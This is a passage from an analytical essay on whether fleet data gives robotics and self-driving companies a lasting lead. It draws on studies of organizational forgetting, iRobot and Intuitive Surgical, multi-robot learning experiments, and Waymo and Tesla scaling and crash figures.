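Some estimates of knowledge loss at shipyards are far higher. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple studied American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. They estimated that only about 3% of a yard's knowledge would survive a year without production. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, which suggests they had learned from the earlier ones, but gained little more from other yards after opening. Thompson later reanalyzed Liberty ship production with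 better data and found a much slower loss of around 4% to 6% a month, which would leave roughly half of the knowledge after a year.

The aircraft result is also disputed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and quickly returned to normal, for both the company's MD-80 and the L-1011. Parts shortages explained much of what looked like forgetting, because when parts run out, workers have to finish aircraft out of order, which takes longer even if they remember everything. Forgetting seems to be real, but the largest estimates of it are probably too high.

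Forgetting can keep a leader in front as well as help followers. *Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) shows that a market with both learning and forgetting can produce aggressive pricing and lasting dominance in cases where learning alone can't. One reason is that a firm with few sales may lose experience as fast as it gains it, while the leader sells enough to maintain its own. The leader then has a reason to cut prices to keep its rival's sales low. According to Caley's *Remaining the Market Leader*, Besanko considers pricing "part of what enforces market dominance" in the model but says the research doesn't settle whether that is bad.

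### What changes when the knowledge is software

A trained policy doesn't get worse when its robots stand idle for a month, and a new robot receives all of it on its first day, whereas a new shipyard had to train thousands of people. The most severe form of forgetting therefore doesn't apply to fleets that run the same software. Engineers can still leave, and data can still go out of date as roads, products and sensors change, but a small company whose sales stop for a year keeps its software. This makes the trap Besanko and colleagues describe less likely.

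An engineer who leaves the leader for a rival can take an understanding of which training methods work, but can't legally take the recordings. The kind of spillovers that helped chip makers should therefore spread methods more than data. However, anyone who gets a copy of the trained network, through a license or theft, gets most of its skill at once, whereas chip makers' factory experience couldn't be copied that quickly.

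A perfect copy of a robot's software may not work perfectly, because the places where robots work differ. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that factories lost some of their knowledge when they moved a new process away from where they had developed it. A robot policy could likewise perform worse in a warehouse with different shelves. The study also found that learning came from deliberate efforts to reduce faults, rather than automatically from making more chips. Similarly, a large fleet is of little use without people and computers to find the failures and retrain the software.

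The robots are still ordinary manufactured goods. A company can keep its control policy private while its hardware suppliers sell what they have learned to everyone, including its competitors.

### iRobot

iRobot had an enormous head start in home robots. It launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and went on to sell more than 50 million robots. But its revenue fell from about $1.6 billion in 2021 to less than $700 million in 2024, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan to hand the company to Picea, its Chinese contract manufacturer and main lender.

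Many of those robots produced no data that iRobot could use, because Roombas had no Wi-Fi for their first thirteen years, until 2015. Later models mapped their owners' homes, but this was only within-user learning, which gave existing owners a small reason to stay.

Recognizing objects was a better opportunity for across-user learning, since a robot trained on many images of cables and shoes can learn to avoid them in any home. In 2021 iRobot released a Roomba with a forward-facing camera for this purpose. But filming inside homes is sensitive, and iRobot told *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that more than 95% of its image dataset came from the homes of employees and of volunteers recruited by other firms. A competitor could have recruited volunteers too, so iRobot's customers' robots gave it much less of an advantage than their number suggests.

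Chinese rivals such as Roborock and Ecovacs also offered features that buyers could see. Many of their robots used laser sensors to map rooms quickly, and the companies sold robots that both vacuumed and mopped, along with docks that washed the mop. iRobot stayed with cameras for navigation and didn't adopt laser sensors widely until 2025. Its images of carpets could not make up for the lack of a mop.

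Debt and tariffs made iRobot's decline worse. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion, but the two dropped the deal in January 2024 because they saw no way to win approval from European regulators. iRobot had borrowed $200 million to keep operating while it waited, and then had to cut about a third of its staff. American tariffs on goods from Vietnam, where it made many of its robots, raised its costs in 2025.

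iRobot's failure is therefore strong evidence against counting machines as a measure of data, but weak evidence against a data lead in driving. Cleaning is a task where a modest amount of data goes a long way, and an occasional missed corner doesn't hurt anyone. Tesla also collects far more from its customers' cars than iRobot did from its customers' homes.

### Surgical robots

Intuitive Surgical, by contrast, dominated robotic surgery on soft tissue for two decades after American regulators cleared its da Vinci robot for general abdominal surgery in 2000. It had about 9,900 systems in hospitals at the end of 2024. Medtronic, one of the world's largest makers of medical devices, didn't get American clearance for its competing Hugo system until December 2025, and then only for urology.

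Fleet data can't explain most of this. A surgeon controls the da Vinci's arms from a console, so a thousand operations make surgeons more skillful but don't teach the robot to operate. Intuitive's engineers surely learned from how surgeons used the machine, as any manufacturer would, but the lessons came slowly and went into the next design rather than straight into every robot.

Other explanations fit the history better. Intuitive held many important patents and merged with its main early rival, Computer Motion, in 2003, ending their patent fight. A hospital that has spent around $2 million on a system and trained its surgeons on it has good reasons not to switch, and it keeps buying Intuitive's instruments and service. A newcomer also has to satisfy regulators for each type of operation. The advantage that most resembles learning comes from the surgeons' skill, which doesn't transfer completely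 from one console to another.

Data could become more important. Intuitive's newest system, the da Vinci 5, has far more computing power than its predecessors and can measure the force its instruments apply. Recordings from it could train software to guide surgeons or carry out small steps such as stitching. Intuitive would have more of these recordings than anyone else, but that lead would come from the hospitals it had already won as customers.

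## How much robots learn from fleet experience

Roombas and da Vinci robots learned very little from one another, so their histories can't show how strong across-user learning is when it works well. Robotics labs have begun to measure this by training one policy on the experience of several robots and counting how often it succeeds. In the largest of these experiments, the success rate kept rising as the fleet grew to 96 robots. It is less clear whether a rival could get the same result without customers, or whether what the robots learn helps with other jobs.

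### The 96-robot experiment

Researchers at Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI ran this experiment in 2026 and described it in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. They call their approach Collective Experience Learning and tested it on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, tightening screws in a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People first taught the robots each task through demonstrations and corrections. After that, training used only movements the robots made on their own.

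After each failure, the software searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments and trains the policy on those more often. It uses failures only to select these moments and never trains the policy to imitate the failed movements.

Each finished policy made 120 attempts, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Before fleet training | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots | 64 robots | 96 robots |
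|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
| Phone charger | 60.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7% | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

On phone packaging, the number of failures in 120 attempts fell from 59 with four robots to 35, 16, 9, 6 and then 2 as the fleet grew. Between four and 64 robots, each doubling of the fleet cut failures by a little over 40% on average. The difference between 6 failures and 2 could easily be chance, but the difference between 16 and 2 is much too large for that. The researchers report only one result for each fleet size, so some of the variation may come from lucky or unlucky training runs.

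Small fleets often made the policy worse. Training with eight robots lowered success on phone packaging from 79.2% to 70.8%, and training with four lowered it to 50.8%. The researchers suspect that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match all the ways the policy failed. A newcomer with only a few robots might therefore do better to keep its original policy than to use this method. The minimum fleet size depends on the task, since four robots were plenty for the phone charger task.

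The training method mattered about as much as the number of robots. Without the search for similar moments, 16 robots reached only 64.2% on phone packaging, less than eight robots achieved with it. Sending new versions of the policy to the robots five times as often lowered another 16-robot fleet's score by 12 percentage points. On this task, a company with a better algorithm could beat a rival with twice as many robots.

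The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of robots from the effect of the amount of data. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much as 16. If only the amount of data matters, 16 robots could match the larger fleet's result by working for six days instead of one. If the robots also need to differ from one another, a small fleet couldn't catch up just by working longer.

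### When people correct the robots

The same researchers also tested an older method, in which the policy learns from human interventions. Their results suggest that differences between robots do matter. Training on a single robot lowered the success rate on the stool task from 63.3% to 1.7% when the policy ran on two other robots of the same model. Training on four robots raised the rate to 80.0%. The researchers think the policy trained on one robot had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

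Adding more robots then brought little or no further gain on three of the five tasks. The success rate with the phone charger was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. On phone packaging it rose only from 65.0% to 67.5% between eight and 16 robots, and on the stool it fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. The other two tasks were still improving at eight robots, the largest fleet the researchers tried on them with this method.

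One possible reason is that people can't watch so many robots closely. Another is that human operators aren't always good teachers. When six operators packed phones by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. The policies trained with the largest fleets beat the operators' average on all five tasks. A policy that already does better than the average operator has little to gain from imitating one.

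A company that relies on human corrections may therefore get little from a very large fleet, however many operators it hires. Collective Experience Learning avoids this limit, but it still needs people to reset the scene and judge the result. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were doing the task at any moment. Resets accounted for much of the idle time, while faults took up 1.3% of the robots' total time.

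### How much time a larger fleet saves

AgiBot's researchers had already tested much smaller fleets in *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), using human corrections to teach robots to restock grocery shelves. After three hours of learning from the fleet's experience, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. Reaching 80% took 174 minutes with one robot, 127 with two and 72 with four.

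Four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used 287 robot-minutes instead of 174. At least up to that level, the larger fleet's lead over a competitor with a single robot was about 100 minutes. The researchers stopped after three hours, so nobody knows whether one robot would eventually have reached 92.5%.

*SOP* also contains the best evidence that robots learn a lot from their own mistakes. For one version of the policy, 80 extra hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Skilled demonstrators rarely get into the awkward positions that a mediocre policy does, so their recordings seldom show how to recover.

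This supports one part of the case for fleet data, because a policy has to be running to make its own mistakes. But it can run in the developer's laboratory as well as in a shop. Practice also didn't replace earlier training, since policies that started with more varied demonstrations were still better after three hours.

Wang and colleagues used a fixed fleet of 16 robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. Their 95% result is an average score rather than a success rate. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea, a robot earned credit for each completed step and half credit for a step with a small flaw or one retry. The policy had scored 88% after training on stored recordings, so live practice added seven points. Most of the gain came on the long tasks, where the score rose from 79% to 91%.

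The algorithm was again very important. With a simpler way of estimating which movements lead to success, live practice raised the score on the long tasks only from 72% to 78%. A rival that copied the fleet but not the method would have gained about half as much.

AgiBot made the robots in all three experiments, and some of its employees co-wrote each paper. The company sells robots, so it benefits if people believe that larger fleets learn faster. But the researchers published the cases where small fleets made policies worse and where human corrections stopped helping, which makes the favorable results easier to trust.

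### A robot in a working library

The Stanford library robot worked outside the laboratory, but Grannen and colleagues found that most of its improvement in identifying books came from the first hour and a half of scanning, which produced about 1,350 usable images. Another 3,700 images added little. A competitor with a similar robot could have got most of the benefit from one afternoon in the library.

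The model still misidentified more than a quarter of the books in a small test of 71 images from ten shelves. More pictures of similar shelves were not enough to fix this, so further progress probably required different data or a better model.

The model's learning carried over to related work. Its accuracy in reading difficult English text, such as blurred or partly hidden words, rose from 24.8% to 46.6%, and its accuracy on difficult Chinese text rose from 30.8% to 38.0%. But the robot did not learn to move better. Its movements followed a fixed routine, and people had to step in 26 times in ten days, usually because it had drifted out of position in the aisle.

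None of the robots in these experiments worked for a paying customer. Companies such as Nomagic and Dyna, which learn from robots at customers' sites, could provide better evidence by publishing how their failure rates change as they add sites.

### Rare failures and the next nine

The 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone in about seven hours. Its policy was still improving, so there were plenty of failures to learn from. Over the same number of attempts, the finished policy would fail about 167 times at a 98.3% success rate, but only about ten times at 99.9%. The table shows how long two fleets would take to record 167 failures, assuming each robot worked at the same pace.

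| Success rate | Failures in 9,834 attempts | Time for 96 robots to record 167 failures | Time for 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 167 | 1 day | 6 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 17 days | 102 days |
| 99.99% | 1 | 170 days | 1,020 days |

The larger fleet is always six times as fast, but the time it saves grows from five days to more than two years. This growing gap is the strongest argument that a large fleet will keep its lead. A rival may reach 99.9% in three months, but few start-ups can wait three years to collect the failures they need to improve further.

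Large fleets also make testing faster. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The 96 robots could complete that many in just over two hours, while two robots would need about 15 days. The published tests are far too small to show such a low failure rate. With 118 successes in 120 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99.5%.

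However, these experiments mostly measured learning that a company would have to finish before it had any customers. Paxton estimates that most real jobs require a success rate of at least 97%, and the phone-packing policy started at 79.2%. Few factories would pay for a robot that fails on about one box in five, so the developer would have to pay for almost all of this practice itself. The data flywheel starts only once customers accept the robot, and the 96-robot experiment stopped at about that point.

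A well-funded rival could also repeat the experiment. It would need 96 robots, 48 graphics processors, people to reset the tables, and one working day after the initial training. That is expensive for a university, but the humanoid makers that raised billions of dollars in 2026 could easily afford it. The rival wouldn't need to have sold any robots or to persuade customers to share data.

Higher reliability would take more practice. If each doubling of the fleet kept cutting failures by a little over 40%, reaching 99.9% success would take about five more doublings, or some 3,000 robots for a day. If only the total amount of practice matters, the original 96 robots could do it in about a month. This is a rough projection from a few fleet sizes on one task, and progress could slow as failures become rarer, because the method learns from them. But on present evidence, a larger fleet mainly gives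 a company a longer head start, which becomes hard for rivals to match only when customers demand extreme reliability.

### Other tasks and other robots

A lead in phone packaging would matter more if it also made the robots better at other jobs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* doesn't test this, because it trains a separate policy for each task. *SOP* compares single-task policies with a multi-task policy in a small test. The multi-task policy succeeded 80% of the time at restocking an open cooler, against 86% for the single-task policy, and both succeeded 75% of the time with a freezer. With only 50 attempts each, the six-point difference could be chance, but training on several tasks clearly didn't bring a large benefit.

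Broader training has helped more. In an experiment at the Toyota Research Institute described in *Physical AI*, Barreiros and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many tasks before teaching it new ones. This cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five compared with training from scratch. That is a real advantage, though smaller than the tenfold reduction that would clearly refute the sceptics. Any company can get a similar head start by licensing a general model, so only the part of the advantage that comes from private fleet data would protect a leader.

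Skills can also carry over between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 controls wheeled robots with arms in homes that were not in its training data, although 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of its training came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. Ai and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies. Adding new bodies helped the policies control unfamiliar robots much more than adding data from the old ones. The best policy then worked on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training. If the same is true of handling objects, it would favor suppliers such as Skild AI, whose software runs on many kinds of robot.

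Variety in training data generally seems to matter more than volume. *Physical AI* cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that policies coped better with unfamiliar places and objects as the number of places and objects in training grew. More demonstrations in places already covered soon stopped helping. All 96 of the phone-packing robots did the same job at one site, so the experiment probably understates what a fleet of that size could learn from 96 different workplaces. The test was also easier than real work, because each robot handled the same objects in roughly the same positions.

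Models also improve steadily with much larger datasets, but on a less useful measure, how accurately they predict a robot's next movement. Generalist AI reported in 2025 that its models with seven billion or more parameters (adjustable numbers) kept improving on this measure as it added training data, while those with about a billion stopped. A company therefore needs enough computing power to train larger models if it is to benefit from more data. But more accurate predictions don't guarantee that a robot works better. In another experiment that *Physical AI* cites, the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded significantly less often than the best version.

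More data can't make up for sensors that miss what a robot needs to detect. In simulations of very precise tasks, the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate grew without bound as the required precision approached the limit set by the robot's sensors and teacher. Adding a wrist camera moved that limit. A manufacturer whose robots keep missing a tight slot may therefore gain more from a better camera, which its rivals can also buy, than from another thousand robots.

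## How much driving fleets learn from more miles

Driving fleets have far more experience than any fleet of robot arms, so they should show more clearly how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. Researchers usually describe this with a power law, the same kind of formula that economists use for factory costs:

error = k × D^(−b)

In the power law error = kD^(−b), D is the amount of data, k is a constant, and b sets how fast error falls. If b is 0.3, ten times the data cuts the error roughly in half, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A hundred times the data cuts it to about a quarter, and a thousand times to about an eighth. A firm with a tenth of the leader's data would therefore have about twice the leader's error, if nothing else differed between them.

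### Measured power laws

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a very large Waymo study, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how a car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The data came from 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's safety drivers rather than its software. At their spring 2026 rate, Tesla's customers cover that distance in under five hours.

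Prediction error fell towards a floor as a power law of the computing power used for training. The best model size grew as computing power to the 0.63, and the best number of training examples as computing power to the 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large but needs only 2.8 times as much data. By the same formula, a firm needs nearly 190 times the computing power to make the best use of ten times the data, so a huge collection of recordings isn't worth much to a firm without enough computing power to train on it.

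But driving models needed a lot of data for their size. With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trained on correspondingly more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of the data shows ordinary driving, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common situations. This fits the argument that large fleets have an advantage.

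Two other studies varied the amount of data directly. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used more than 30,000 hours of driving in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They measured error as the distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's, and found a b of 0.188. Ten times the data cuts the error by 35%, and halving the error takes 40 times the data.

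In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of Nvidia's data. Their b was about 0.4, but it applied only to the error above a floor that more data doesn't lower. At 8,192 hours, their smaller model was so close to this floor that cutting its error by 5% would take about 273,000 more hours. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would cut the error by only about 7%.

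A larger model reached the same error with 63% less data, so the floor partly reflected the model's size. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that a model gains more from extra data when it also learns to predict how the scene will develop, instead of learning only from what the driver did. A company with less data can therefore sometimes get lower error from the data it has by using a larger model or a better training method.

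A company can also choose its data more carefully. Zheng and colleagues picked two rare situations that their model handled badly, such as merging from a side road onto a main road, and doubled the number of examples of each while keeping the total amount of data constant. Error in those situations fell by 10% to 17%. Based on their curve for overall error, doubling the entire dataset of two million examples would cut average error by about 12%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced error in those situations about as much as two million more ordinary ones would reduce average error. A large fleet is still useful for finding such examples.

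### Lower error and fewer crashes

None of these studies measured crashes on real roads. Baniodeh and colleagues came closest by testing their models in simulation, where failures again fell towards a floor as computing power grew. But they counted a failure whenever the car caused a collision or travelled much farther or less far along its route than the human driver had, so an overly cautious car could fail without endangering anyone. They also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for failures. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a stronger claim than the study does, that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data will improve performance.

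The other two studies found a weaker link. In Zheng and colleagues' study, simulated safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, even though the planned paths kept getting closer to the human ones. In Naumann and colleagues' simulation of lane-keeping on quiet highways, the distance a car drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometer, after 256 hours of training data. That distance is very poor for a car and shows how simple their system was. The likely cause, as with robots, is that skilled demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake.

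*Apollo World* (2026) reports a case in which a model's collision rate did not track how closely it copied human driving. The model, which moves road users in simulation, first learned from recorded driving and had a collision rate of 1.60%. Further training on recorded behavior, with the model now acting in simulation, lowered its average position error from 0.79 to 0.74 meters but barely changed the collision rate. Reinforcement learning then cut the collision rate to 0.60%, while the position error rose back to 0.78 meters.

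### California's disengagement reports

Before robotaxis were common, people often judged self-driving cars by their disengagements, when the software hands control to a human or a test driver takes over. California required companies testing such cars to report disengagements every year. Waymo reported one per 1,200 miles in 2015, when it was still Google's self-driving project, and one per 30,000 miles in 2020.

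The rate fell by a factor of about 24 while the total distance Waymo had reported in the state grew about elevenfold. With a b of 0.3, eleven times the data would only halve the error, so better sensors, better software and changes in how and where Waymo tested probably explain most of the improvement. In 2021, as Waymo expanded in San Francisco and drove several times as many test miles, the rate went back up to one per 8,000 miles. Its software is very unlikely to have become four times worse, so the filings were a poor measure of learning even within one company.

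Disengagement rates were worse for comparing companies. Each firm decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and a firm that tested on wide suburban roads would look better than one that tested downtown. In 2020 Cruise reported almost the same rate as Waymo, and three years later it lost its permits. Tesla reported hardly any test miles because it classed its software as driver assistance, and James (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the company hasn't released detailed disengagement data for its robotaxis either. The measure also stops working once a company succeeds, because a car with nobody at the wheel has no test driver to take over.

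### Crash rates over time

In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported more than 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million miles up to the end of March and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury. The serious-injury figure may have improved between the two reports, but both reports give running totals that mix old software with new, and a handful of serious crashes could shift them. The totals are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it is hard to tell from them how fast the cars are improving.

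Tesla's figures for supervised driving measure the car and an attentive human together. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver. Experts object that Tesla doesn't count crashes the way NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, does.

Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, uses NHTSA's reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) to argue that Tesla's software is getting worse. It counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which airbags deployed while driver assistance was on, up from about 350 a year earlier. It finds that crashes grew faster than miles driven and points to city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles.

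City driving explains little of the rise, because it accounted for 42% of miles and only 44% of crashes. If NHTSA and Tesla classify roads the same way, a shift of six percentage points toward city driving would have raised the overall rate by less than 1%. The counts may include crashes with Tesla's simpler Autopilot, and drivers may be paying less attention as the software improves. Still, if Motorhead is right, Tesla's supervised crash rate rose while its fleet collected more miles than ever.

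The robotaxis are a better test because no customer is supervising them. Tesla's Austin fleet, with safety monitors mostly still aboard, had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026, according to Sina Auto (新浪汽车). That is one crash per 57,000 miles. The table combines Motorhead's monthly counts of driverless crashes with Tesla's mileage announcements.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles added | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
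|---|---|---|---|
| Late January to July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
| August | 620,000 | 9 | 69,000 |
| September | Nearly 1 million | 6 | About 160,000 |

The rows are approximate because Tesla announced its totals on 22 July and 3 September, not at the end of each month. The robotaxis' mileage seems to have grown at least as fast as their crashes, though Motorhead concludes from the jump in crashes in August that they became less safe. September was much better. This is encouraging for Tesla, but it doesn't establish a trend, because there were so few crashes and reports can arrive late.

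The crash counts include minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused. In July, Tesla told investors that it had had "zero notable incidents" in its 380,000 miles, according to Fox Business, but its driverless cars had been in about three reported crashes a month since May. These numbers are hard to compare with Waymo's, because Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers for each type of crash, while Tesla's driverless fleet is still too small for a useful comparison on serious injuries.

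### Ten billion miles and 271 million

Waymo was far ahead of Tesla in driverless service, despite Tesla's much larger mileage. Tesla's customers had passed 10 billion supervised miles by May 2026. At the rate they drove that spring, they would need a little over nine days to match all the driverless miles Waymo had covered by the end of June.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles supervised by customers | More than 10 billion | None |
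| Driverless miles since | January 2026 | 2020 |
| Total driverless miles, mid-2026 | 380,000 | 271 million |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week, October) | 3.9 million (average, April to June) |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |

Tesla's driverless total had passed one million miles by 3 September, six weeks after the figure of 380,000, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla didn't explain whether this includes rides with a safety monitor or testing before the service opened. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) describes the miles as 无人驾驶, literally "driving with no person", but Chinese writers also use the term loosely for any self-driving.

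The 10 million total could be entirely driverless. Tesla had nearly 2 million driverless miles at the end of September and probably a little over 3 million by 18 October, the end of a week in which it drove 558,000 miles. To reach 10 million by 2 December, its weekly mileage would have to grow by about 17% each week, and Tesla had described its growth in September as double-digit. By December the fleet would be driving about 1.4 million miles a week, or some 150 miles a day for each of the 1,300 or so cars that Kothari reports. That is plausible for a taxi, but only Tesla can confirm it. Even at that rate, the fleet would be driving well under half of Waymo's weekly mileage in the spring.

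Waymo passed its first 1 million driverless miles in January 2023 and had about 7 million by the end of that October. If Tesla's 10 million miles are driverless, Tesla went from 1 million to 10 million in three months.

### Why Waymo led with fewer miles

Tesla has about 37 times as many supervised miles as Waymo had driverless miles in June. At the value of b that Zheng and colleagues measured, 37 times as much data would roughly halve a model's error. The change of training method in *Apollo World* cut simulated collisions by a larger fraction. So even if every mile were equally useful, Waymo could make up for Tesla's advantage with better methods or equipment.

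The kind of data probably matters too, since a supervising driver who takes over cuts the event short. But supervised miles still seem useful, because Waymo's own scaling study trained entirely on human driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that ten miles of watching other road users were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Human driving can teach a car a great deal about how to drive, though it may be much less useful for showing what goes wrong when the car drives alone.

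Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Musk has called lidar a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's experience has settled that cameras alone aren't enough. But all of Waymo's cars carry lidar, so their record can't show how they would have done without it. Tesla's driverless cars show that cameras are enough to start a service, but it will take many more miles to find out whether cameras are enough to match Waymo's injury record.

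Waymo made its problem easier by using detailed maps and restricting where its cars drive. The maps speed up testing in a new area, and Waymo can keep its cars inside that area, while Tesla's customers expect FSD to work on almost any road. A company that operates only in part of Phoenix needs data on fewer rare events than one that operates across the whole country. Paxton makes a similar point about robots, which become reliable sooner when engineers narrow their task. Tesla has also moved in this direction by limiting its taxis to particular cities. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that Tesla's expansion plans include screening for dangerous railroad crossings.

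Driverless mileage also depends on how much risk a company and its regulators will accept. Tesla kept monitors in its Austin cars for about seven months before it began to remove them, and could have had more driverless miles by July 2026 if it had accepted more risk. California still requires monitors in Tesla's Bay Area cars, but most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. Regulation can't explain much of the gap between Tesla and Waymo, because Waymo met California's requirements and Tesla had only 380,000 driverless miles in July even though Texas allowed driverless cars.

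Waymo also started earlier, in 2009. Its engineers had years to work on problems that no amount of customer driving would solve by itself, such as what a car should do when it can't continue and no one is available to guide it.

### The "false summit"

In an August 2026 post, Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It said a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors and simulations can mask difficulties that a driverless car would have to handle. The post never names Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* describes it as a rebuke of Tesla's whole strategy.

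Tesla doesn't seem to have answered the post directly. Electrek says Tesla's supporters would reply that the company is close to software that works everywhere and would then overtake Waymo quickly. Later, in October, Musk attacked Waymo's record of hitting animals while promoting a Tesla update for detecting them at night. When he dismissed the race with Waymo later that month, Lambert points out, he was comparing Tesla's latest week in Austin with Waymo's spring average, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late.

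Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Supervised driving can therefore lead to a driverless service, contrary to the strongest reading of Waymo's claim. The evidence does support a weaker reading, that a company still has a lot to learn once the human leaves the car. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash.

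If driverless miles matter most, as this version of Waymo's argument holds, that also helps Tesla. A company that is behind can start collecting those miles as soon as its software is safe enough to launch, and Tesla is now adding them quickly.

### What Tesla's growth shows

Tesla's expansion in the second half of 2026 looks a lot like what supporters of the data view predicted. By September its cars were driving without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The software worked in one city after another, as Musk had forecast, and ten billion miles of varied driving are a plausible reason.

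Cheap cars explain the growth at least as well. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* predicted that Tesla would expand quickly once it had proved its service, because its cars are cheap. A company can increase its mileage twentyfold in a few months by putting more cars on the road, even if its software learns nothing. The cities Tesla chose are also fairly similar, with wide roads, little snow and permissive rules.

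Crash rates would distinguish between these explanations better than mileage does. If Tesla's software learned to handle unfamiliar places from supervised miles, its cars should be about as safe in their first months in Tampa as they are in Austin, and should approach Waymo's injury rate after far fewer driverless miles than Waymo needed. If Tesla's growth comes mainly from its factories, the crash rate should be worse in each new city and improve only with local experience. Tesla hasn't published its driverless mileage by city in enough detail to check. So far, its growth shows that a company with a huge number of supervised miles can expand quickly once it starts driverless service. But Waymo started years earlier without them, so a lead in supervised miles didn't keep a rival out of the market.

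## Whether rivals can get equivalent data without a fleet

Waymo opened a driverless service without billions of miles of driving data from customers' cars. A robot maker without customers has even more ways to get data. It can pay people to operate robots or handheld grippers, collect video of people at work, run simulations, or download datasets that others have released.

Most studies of these methods compare them with teleoperation, which a laboratory can pay for without selling any robots. A finding that video beats "robot data" therefore usually means that video beats another substitute for deployment data.

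### Paid teleoperation

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics runs a training site of nearly 6,000 square meters with more than 150 robots (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). Its rooms imitate homes, shops, factories and medical facilities. Operators steer a robot through a short task, such as wiping a stove, and repeat it many times.

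A shift lasts about eight hours, but operators spend part of it arranging props and tidying up, so they record for about six. Three rounds of quality checks leave three or four usable hours, the site's director, Xia Hualin, says in *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The center puts its capacity at up to 180,000 hours a year. At that rate, it would need a little under three years to match Generalist AI's half a million hours.

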